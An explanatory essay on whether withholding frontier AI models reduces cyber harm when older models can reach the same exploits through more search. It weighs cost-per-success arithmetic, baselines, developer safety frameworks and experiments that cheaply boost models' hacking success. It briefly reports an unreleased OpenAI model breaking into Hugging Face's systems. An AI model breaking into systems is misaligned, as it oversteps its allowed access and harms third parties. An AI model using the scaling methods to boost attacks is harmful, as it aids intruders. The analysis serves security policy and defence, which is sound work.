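# Does withholding a frontier AI model reduce harm when earlier models can find the same exploits by searching longer?

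## What does it mean to withhold a model, and why is it done?

Withholding an AI model means finishing it but not making it generally available. The developer may keep it for its own staff or share it with a small number of outside organisations. Developers have done this occasionally since 2019, but it became a question of security policy in 2026. By then the newest frontier models (the most capable of their time) could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The same skills help people who repair software, so a developer with such a model has to decide who gets it first. How much that decision achieves depends on what others can already do with the models they have.

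### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability to attack the software, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

The WannaCry attack involved all three. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, on the damage to the National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry spread through a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had known about for several years. The agency had built an exploit for it without telling Microsoft. During those years the flaw was a zero-day, a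 vulnerability its vendor does not yet know about. When Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, the flaw became an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability, often with a patch that many users have not installed.

Many NHS bodies were among those users. The National Audit Office found that the service's IT arm had sent critical alerts in March and April telling them to patch. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was still running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, according to the law firm Penningtons in *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*. STV News reported in *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack* that hospitals cancelled almost 19,500 appointments, by the auditors' estimate, and that five had to divert ambulances. The attack came about two months after the patch. This pattern is common. In *Assessing Claude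 Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days, partly because a patch shows an attacker where the flaw was.

An attacker who starts from nothing must first find a flaw, either by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The attacker must then confirm that the flaw is real, since people and models both report many that are not. Flaws that corrupt a program's memory are easy to confirm because a standard tool detects the corruption as it happens. Such a tool is a verifier, an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. The next step, building the exploit, is often much harder. A single flaw may permit only one forbidden act, such as reading a piece of memory, so the attacker may have to chain two to four flaws to get past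 a modern operating system's defences. The attacker then has to deliver the exploit to its target, over the network or through a web page that the victim opens. Finally, the attacker has to move through the victim's network from the first machine to the ones that hold something of value.

A model can be strong at one of these jobs and weak at another. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI warns against conflating finding flaws with building exploits. Much of the disagreement over withholding arises because people have different jobs in mind.

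An attacker needs only a working exploit, but a defender must find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should get a new model first because their work takes longer.

### The range of release choices

A developer can release a model fully, withhold it entirely, or allow limited access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The practical choices for models with strong security skills are as follows.

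The most closed arrangement is internal use only. The next is partner access, where the developer picks the organisations and sets the terms. With vetted access, security professionals apply and the developer checks their identity and work. With general access, anyone can sign up, and the developer relies on safeguards (filters that block requests or answers that look like attacks) instead of vetting. In all of these arrangements, the model stays on servers where the developer can set rules, watch how people use it and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the name for this, "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

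A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and change them. Nobody can recall the copies, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. Commey (2026) allows in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that default safeguards may still deter casual misusers.

Withholding a model means limiting it to internal use or to chosen partners, and it can be temporary. In 2019 OpenAI, citing the risk of misuse, at first released only a small version of its text generator GPT-2. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Commey calls this rollout "the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument".

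### The decision of 7 April 2026

The present argument began with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from the US company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. On 7 April the company announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Access would go to members of a new programme, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, an open-source software non-profit. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.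 The terms restricted the model's use to cybersecurity.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

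Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding Mythos Preview were about timing. It wrote that the model had turned up thousands of serious flaws, and that all the major operating systems and browsers were affected. Its researchers reported a larger improvement in building exploits, which the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost always failed to do on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to have models with similar abilities before long, and some of those models might be in the hands of people with no commitment to using them safely. It also said that it still needed safeguards able to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try new ones first on a less risky model. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzing tools did, but they worry that attackers could gain more during the transition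 if developers release models carelessly.

Anthropic was therefore trying to gain lead time, the period between a model's restricted debut and the general availability of equal capability without the same safeguards. It expected this period to be short, forecasting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In the same announcement, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Later that month, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models. By 6 October, Anthropic was opening its strongest models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of vetted access, and it moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

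Anthropic chose to withhold the model in April. No law required it to, and according to the system card, neither did its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. The Decoder reported that critics accused the company of fearmongering to hold the public's attention until it had enough computing power to serve the model widely. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published in Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan mention the same speculation about scarce chips, but see the model as a real but incremental step. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build buzz, but thought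 the caution was justified. Even if a chip shortage influenced the decision, the company could still be right about the danger.

A more substantial complaint is that many defenders were left out. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source developers thought the world would be safer if every defender had the model. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and David Lie accept that the largest vendors should patch first, but argue that about fifty organisations cannot replace the expertise of a whole research community, especially for medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. They also object that outsiders could not check the decision because Anthropic had not published the model's false-alarm rate. They note that OpenAI was by then also withholding its own GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public.

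### The objection from search, and the reply from cost

All of this assumes that people without the withheld model cannot do what people with it can. Many critics deny that. They point out that finding flaws is largely a matter of search, which means spending more computing time on a task through longer runs, repeated attempts or many agents working in parallel. Mythos Preview worked this way too. Carlini and colleagues report that its best-known find, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, came from about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

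An older model will succeed less often per run, but runs are cheap and an attacker needs only one success. Much also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, chooses targets, runs attempts and checks results. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE summed this up as "the moat is the system, not the model". His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small open-weight models could recognise flaws from Anthropic's announcement once someone had isolated the relevant code. AISLE sells a competing product, and Fort concedes that the tests do not show open models finding and weaponising such a flaw from start to finish. But Anthropic's own research also lends the objection some support. Using Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, its researchers had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. The model had even built exploits for the Firefox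 browser's JavaScript engine, though only twice in several hundred attempts.

If the critics are right, withholding a model may even increase harm. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can steal the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign release, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project often can do none of these. Commey's analysis assumes that attackers and defenders who lack access each obtain an adequate substitute at some random time. Restriction then gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they tend to find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey does not conclude that developers should release every model, because the analysis also includes opportunists, who would attack if it were easy and have few substitutes.

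Those opportunists are where the reply begins. It can grant that older models reach many of the same flaws and still hold that the price matters. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack to a criminal who wants money as

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit)

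Suppose an attacker could make $3 from each of a program's 10,000 users, or $30,000 in total (the figures are invented). If finding the flaw and building the exploit takes $50,000 of expert labour, the attacker would lose $20,000, so they leave the program alone. If a new model cuts that cost to $2,000, the attack earns $28,000, and so does an attack on every similar program. Many more attacks are now worth making, though all of them were possible before. Carlini and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why attackers have mostly ignored software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. They wrote in May 2025, when models were still worse than experts at this work, so they expected models to give the most capable attackers little help, an expectation that is now out of date.

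Failed attempts cost money too, so the cost of searching longer should be measured per success, as the total spending on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An attack is effort-limited when available tools can achieve it, but only with more time, money or labour than attackers are willing to spend. It is capability-limited when available tools cannot achieve it at any realistic budget. If earlier models can find the same exploits by searching longer, many attacks were not capability-limited before April 2026. They may still have been effort-limited, in which case a method that took less time, money or labour would bring in more attackers and let each of them attack more often.

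A frontier model can reduce the skill and time needed to write an exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Speed matters most for n-days. Turning a published patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Mythos Preview did it for one intricate flaw in the Linux operating system in under a day, for less than $2,000. WannaCry infected a great many unpatched machines about two months after Microsoft released its patch, and an exploit that is ready the day after a patch will have even more unpatched machines to target.

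On this view, a delay is useful even if it only postpones the cheap version of an attack, provided that defenders use the time. Landolt and colleagues analyse a game in which giving both sides the new model at once does not help the defender, whose task still takes longer, but giving it to the defender first does. They estimate what each side can do using a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Commey adds that the chosen defenders must have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the model's general release. If attackers can get the same results from an older model with a few thousand dollars of computing time, they may have that substitute on the first day.

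## How would one measure the harm that withholding prevents?

The harm that withholding prevents is the difference between the damage attackers do while a developer holds a model back and the damage they would have done if the developer had released it. Nobody can observe both, so any estimate depends on what the release is compared with and on a theory of which attacks it would have added.

### Marginal risk

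The idea of comparing in this way comes from an earlier debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. One of their examples comes from biology. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, so the fact that the model knows these things is weak evidence of added danger. They adapt a method from computer security into six steps:

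1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what the release adds once those risks and defences are taken into account.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, including by using the new models themselves.
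6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated vulnerability detection as it stood in February 2024. Attackers already had fuzzers and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders could use the same tools and also had layered defences and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. That judgment is out of date, but one of its assumptions still matters, namely that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers. A developer that gives a new model to chosen defenders first is trying to make that assumption true.

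The framework is not enough to judge withholding because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks or count the opportunity cost of not releasing. In security, that opportunity cost includes harm from flaws that defenders would have fixed if they had the model. The framework's six steps also do not produce a number, but a simple cost model can help produce one for attacks on software.

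### The cost of one success

Let c be the cost of one attempt at an exploit, v the cost of checking whether it worked, and p the chance that it did. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects the others, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so each success costs (c + v)/p. The attacker also needs a harness. If it costs F to build and the attacker uses it against N targets, then

cost per success = (c + v)/p + F/N

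An attacker goes ahead when

expected gain > cost per success + expected cost of being caught

An attacker's expected loss from being caught is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the attacker would then lose. A spy agency's gain is what it would pay for access to the target.

When the cost per success falls, smaller targets become worth attacking. *Offense at Scale*, a post by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a software company with 50 staff. Its defences may be poor, but expert intruders leave it alone today because they have more valuable targets.

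These quantities also define effort-limited and capability-limited exactly. For a given attack, let B be the most that any realistic attacker would spend on it. The attack is effort-limited if the tools available without the withheld model can achieve it for B or less, but attackers decline because the gain does not exceed the cost per success plus the expected loss from being caught. It is capability-limited if the cost per success is greater than B, or if those tools can never succeed. Some attacks are neither, because they are already worth making with those tools. Both labels can change as tools improve, and an attack that is effort-limited for a criminal may already be worthwhile for a state.

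Withholding a model can therefore stop only attacks that are worth more than they would cost with the new model but less than they cost with the old one. Attackers would still use the old model for more valuable attacks, and less valuable ones would not be worth making even with the new model.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. An old, public model costs $10 an attempt and succeeds 0.5% of the time, so a success takes 200 attempts on average and costs $2,000. A new model costs $50 an attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, so a success costs about $71. For simplicity, suppose the harness is free and nobody gets caught. Withholding the new model stops attacks worth between $71 and $2,000 to the attacker. An attack worth $5,000 goes ahead either way, as critics of withholding would predict.

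That calculation assumes that checking costs nothing. This is nearly true for flaws that corrupt memory, because software can check them automatically. But a flaw in the rules for which customers can see which bank accounts causes no crash, so a person may have to read and test each report. Suppose this costs $100 in labour per attempt.

| | Cost per success, old model | Cost per success, new model | Attacks that withholding stops |
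|---|---|---|---|
| Free checking | $2,000 | $71 | Those worth $71 to $2,000 |
| $100 of human checking per attempt | $22,000 | $214 | Those worth $214 to $22,000 |

Now withholding stops the $5,000 attack. The models and their success rates are the same, but the attacker must pay for 200 checks with the old model and only one or two with the new one. At an hour per check, each success with the old model also takes five working weeks of checking, and if the flaw is an n-day, many potential victims may have patched by then. Two people can therefore agree on how often each model succeeds and still disagree about withholding because they have different kinds of flaw in mind.

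A better harness can reduce the difference. Suppose it automatically discards nine in ten of the old model's attempts without losing any real successes, and a person checks the rest. The average cost of checking then falls to $10 per attempt and a success costs $4,000, so an attack worth $5,000 becomes worthwhile again. This result depends heavily on how many false alarms reach a person, so it would help to know the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie complained Anthropic had not published.

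A harness that costs $100,000 to build adds $10,000 per target for an attacker with ten targets, but only $100 per target for an attacker with a thousand. Large operations can therefore get more out of an old model than small ones can, and withholding hinders small operations most. Large operations lose this advantage if somebody publishes a good harness for free.

The rest of an attack can cost more than finding the exploit. If moving through the victim's network and collecting a ransom takes $20,000 of labour with either model, then with free checking the whole attack costs $22,000 with the old model and $20,071 with the new one. That saving of less than 9% would change few decisions to attack. For this reason, Irregular looks at whether models speed up the steps that used to require scarce experts, and criticises early evaluations for focusing on whether a model could carry out a whole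 intrusion alone.

### When the old model never succeeds

As p approaches zero, the cost per success grows without limit. At $10 an attempt, a success costs $100,000 on average if one attempt in 10,000 works, and $10 million if one in a million does. If p is exactly zero, no amount of searching with the earlier model will work, and withholding the new model stops every attack worth more than $71 unless the attacker has another way in. Attackers usually do, since they can hire an expert or buy an exploit, so the old cost in the calculation should be the cost of the cheapest alternative of any kind. If that is an expert who charges $50,000, withholding stops attacks worth between $71 and $50,000.

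Showing that p is zero is hard. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% will fail 200 times in a row about 37% of the time, so 200 failures do not rule that rate out. A common rule of thumb is that n failures with no successes give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a given cost per success, testers must therefore spend about three times that amount on attempts that all fail. At $10 per attempt, ruling out $2,000 takes about 600 failures and $6,000. Ruling out $100,000 takes $300,000, which is more than most tests spend on a single target. A short run of failures therefore cannot show whether an attack is impossible for the old model or only expensive.

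An average success rate can also be misleading. A rate of 0.5% across many targets might mean 1% on half of them and zero on the rest. Half the attacks would then cost $1,000 each, and the others would fail however long the model ran.

### From attacks to harm

The number of attacks stopped still has to be converted into harm:

net harm prevented = (attacks stopped per month × harm per attack × months of lead time) − harm because defenders lack the model

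The harm per attack is the victim's loss, which can be far larger than the attacker's gain. An attacker who collects $1,000 from a clinic may have closed it for a week. Suppose, again with invented figures, that withholding stops 40 attacks a month over a lead time of six months, and that each attack would have done $50,000 of harm. Withholding then prevents $12 million of harm. If defenders suffer $9 million of losses that the model would have helped them prevent, the net benefit is $3 million. If those losses are $15 million, withholding causes $3 million more harm than it prevents.

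The same cost formula applies to defenders. A volunteer who maintains a free program and has $500 to spend on finding a flaw can afford the new model at $71 per success, but not the old one at $2,000. Withholding the new model therefore raises the cost of finding flaws for defenders without access as well as for attackers. Partner access reduces the cost to defenders, at least where the partners maintain the software that attackers would have chosen.

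When the lead time ends, attackers can begin the attacks that withholding stopped, unless someone has fixed the flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. If defenders do little with that time, withholding mostly postpones the harm.

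The hardest number to estimate is how many attacks have a value between the two costs. Testers can measure prices and success rates, but nobody has a list of the attacks that criminals considered and rejected. The calculation also holds only if attackers can pay for every profitable attack. An attacker with only $20,000 could buy ten successes with the old model or 280 with the new one, so withholding the new model would also prevent some attacks that were already worthwhile with the old one.

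### Which baseline?

The example compares the new model with today's public models, but other baselines are possible. Suppose that without AI, an expert would charge $50,000 for the same exploit, and that a rival will release a model as good as the withheld one in two months. Compared with a world without AI, the new model makes an attack worth $10,000 profitable. Compared with today's public models, it adds nothing to that attack, because the old model can already find the exploit for $2,000. Withholding the new model does prevent an attack worth $1,000, but only for two months, until the rival's model makes that attack profitable.

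The right baseline for a decision about one model is what attackers will have if the developer withholds it. At first they will have today's public models, and later they will have rivals' models as those appear. This baseline requires a forecast, though, and a developer that wants to release has a reason to predict that its rivals will release soon. A world without AI is a better baseline for a government deciding whether the industry has created too much risk. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for hypothetical baselines, but warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards can fail. A withheld model can also leak or be stolen.

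Developers use different baselines in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that will lead them to add safeguards or stop. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one condition for tracking a risk closely is that it is "net new", meaning that people could not achieve the same outcome at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost with the tools of about 2021. Because the test includes cost, it can cover effort-limited attacks. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a later baseline, for example a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

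Other baselines change over time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the cyber thresholds of six developers. It reports that Amazon counts only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so each time anyone publishes a more capable model, the next one has to do more to cross that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, uses both fixed and changing baselines. Its lowest cyber tier includes help equivalent to public resources, while one of its tiers for biological and chemical weapons keeps the 2021 baseline.

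None of the cyber thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison gives a cost in dollars. Several depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningfully", and the Forum accepts that developers have to judge for themselves what these mean. Developers could therefore agree that a new model cuts the cost of an exploit from $2,000 to $71 and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

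### Many small steps

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose ten releases in a row, from different developers, each cut the cost per success by 30%. The cost falls from $2,000 to about $56, yet each developer can truthfully say that its model was only a modest improvement on what was already public. Measuring against a baseline from a fixed date, before the first release, would show the full 97% fall.

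Using rivals' next models as the baseline can also make the reasoning circular. Two developers may each justify releasing a dangerous model by assuming that the other will soon release one regardless, although both might have held back if they had been able to agree.

The objection is right about the total risk, but it does not show that one developer can reduce it much alone. If the other nine release their models anyway, the tenth gains only the time until one of them reaches the same capability by withholding its own. The objection therefore supports rules that bind all developers, and reporting total risk alongside marginal risk, more than it supports any one company withholding a model. Help from models can add up across attackers as well as across releases. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to count help that might upset the balance between attack and defence only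 because so many novices receive it.

### How developers treat rivals' releases

Anthropic changed its position on this in February 2026. Until then, it had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now allows for "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. This assumes that the other systems' risks are unavoidable, which the circular reasoning described above puts in doubt.

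If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must both approve. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. This partly answers the objection about small steps, because readers can see the total as well as the company's own addition.

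Anthropic's policy commits it to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances, but would not have required it to withhold Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills. "Highly capable" here refers to automating AI research, and none of the policy's four capability thresholds is about cyberattacks. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

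Reactions to the change were mixed. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee pointed out that the company had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

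In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The condition about overall risk is open to the objection that a series of small adjustments could each meet it and together add up to a large increase in risk.

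In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company suspected that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its highest level of cyber capability. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level under the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The rating describes Astra's capabilities, but to estimate how much harm withholding it would have prevented, one would also need to know how much it costs to develop the same exploits with older models.

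## How far can more search make up for a weaker model?

An attacker whose model rarely succeeds can try again, let each attempt run longer, or improve the harness around the model. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that all three help, often for a few dollars. But newer models also gain from extra search, so extra search does not always narrow the gap between an older model and a newer one.

### Why hacking suits search

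Search works best when success is easy to recognise and a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that much of hacking meets both conditions. An attacker who has broken a cipher can read the message, and one who has got into a database can see its private records. A program can check for these results, so it can make thousands of attempts without a person judging any of them.

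Many targets also allow unlimited retries. An attacker can install the same browser or server software that a victim uses and attack that copy without the vendor or the victim seeing it. The attacker can then restore the copy to its original state and try again, or attack hundreds of copies at once.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

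1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, a model with a tenth of the success rate per attempt needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same overall chance of success. If its attempts also cost a tenth as much, the attacker pays no more in total, and may lose no time if the attempts run in parallel.

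Real attempts, however, are not independent. Runs of the same model share its training, instructions and blind spots, so they tend to look in the same places. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a real codebase whose flaws were not public, running each combination twice. On average, a single run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in both runs together, so a second run was useful but mostly found the same flaws again. Different models overlapped less. The best combination found only 60% of the 265 confirmed flaws, and 14% of the flaws turned up with just one model. An attacker who mixes several cheap models may therefore do better than one who repeatedly runs the best of them.

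An average success rate also hides differences between targets. If a model averages 1% on its first attempts at 100 programs because it has a 1% chance on each, 100 attempts per program will break about 63 of them. If it instead has a 50% chance on two programs and no chance on the other 98, it will soon break those two, and more attempts won't break any others.

Most real sets of tasks fall between these extremes, so the average success rate rises more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Wei and colleagues cite a common approximation in which the share of tasks solved within k attempts is exp(−a × k^(−b)), where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. With a = 3 and b = 0.3 (invented values), a model solves 5% of tasks in one attempt, 22% within ten, 47% within 100 and 69% within 1,000. If each attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would solve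 over 99% of tasks within 100 attempts.

Testers estimate such curves from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs on a task succeeded, the chance that a random batch of k of those runs includes a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in 12 runs, a batch of four includes a success about 75% of the time.

### A cheap improvement in 2025

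Wei and colleagues used this kind of measurement to see how much an attacker could improve a model with very little money. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a contest for high-school students. In these hacking exercises, the solver proves success by submitting a hidden piece of text. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds of interaction, the model solved 58% of the puzzles on average.

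The researchers then set a budget of eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, which cost under $36. Within that budget they raised the score to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. In the best method, the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before the next. Simply retrying and allowing longer runs also helped, with diminishing returns. In long runs, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

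Training the model on 33 of its own successful runs made it better at puzzles it had not seen. With more training, however, its attempts became less varied, and repeating them helped less. An attacker who plans to make many attempts may therefore prefer a model that is less accurate on the first try but whose attempts vary more.

The puzzles were easy, and the model is now far behind the frontier. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can cheaply improve a model's results, but it provides little evidence about problems far beyond the model's ability.

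### When the target notices

An attacker cannot restore a live network after each failure. Wei and colleagues give the examples of a login page that locks accounts after several wrong passwords and a server that blocks an address after a suspicious database query. They assume the attacker gets only one attempt at such targets.

Real intruders often get more than one, but each failure carries a risk. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the intruder detected and shut out. An intruder who keeps trying until one thing or the other happens succeeds with probability

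p / (p + d − pd)

If d is 5%, a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts gets in 17% of the time, and one that succeeds in 10% of attempts gets in 69% of the time. These figures already assume unlimited attempts, so more persistence would not raise them. Against a copy of the target in the attacker's own lab, both models would eventually succeed, though the weaker one would cost more to run. Withholding a stronger model can therefore make more difference to the parts of an attack that happen on the victim's network than to the search for flaws beforehand.

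This protection depends on the attacker wanting a particular victim. A ransomware gang that will accept any of several thousand companies gets a fresh attempt by moving on to the next one. Wei and colleagues point out that an intruder can also study a target first, build an imitation of it and practise on that, although the imitation will lack whatever the intruder failed to discover.

### Longer runs

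An attacker can also let each attempt run longer. Until late 2025 this rarely helped much, because models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular found that this had changed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of interaction. The software running the models periodically condensed the record of each attempt, because records this long do not fit in a model's working memory.

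The newer models kept improving with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. The older ones improved too, but less. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

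When a model's success rate rises by a steady amount with each doubling of tokens, each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

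These budgets are still cheap. An AISI run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell as the limit rose, then climbed again because the extra money went into runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker trying to minimize spending would therefore abandon an unsuccessful run at some point and start again.

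The best way to divide a token budget depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On TerminalBench, a test of general computer work through typed commands, ten attempts sharing 10 million tokens solved 72% of tasks, while one long attempt with the same budget solved 66%. Below about 5 million tokens, the long attempt did better because the short ones ran out of tokens before making much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, so repeated attempts helped older models catch up a little on this test.

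### Do older models level off sooner?

McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at AISI, also examined two sets of hacking results. The first covered 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

The success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens, so an attacker with a year-old model could still have succeeded more often by using more tokens. But the newer models' success rates rose faster as the budget grew. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its rate of improvement was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. On these tasks, giving every model a larger budget widened the gap between old and new models.

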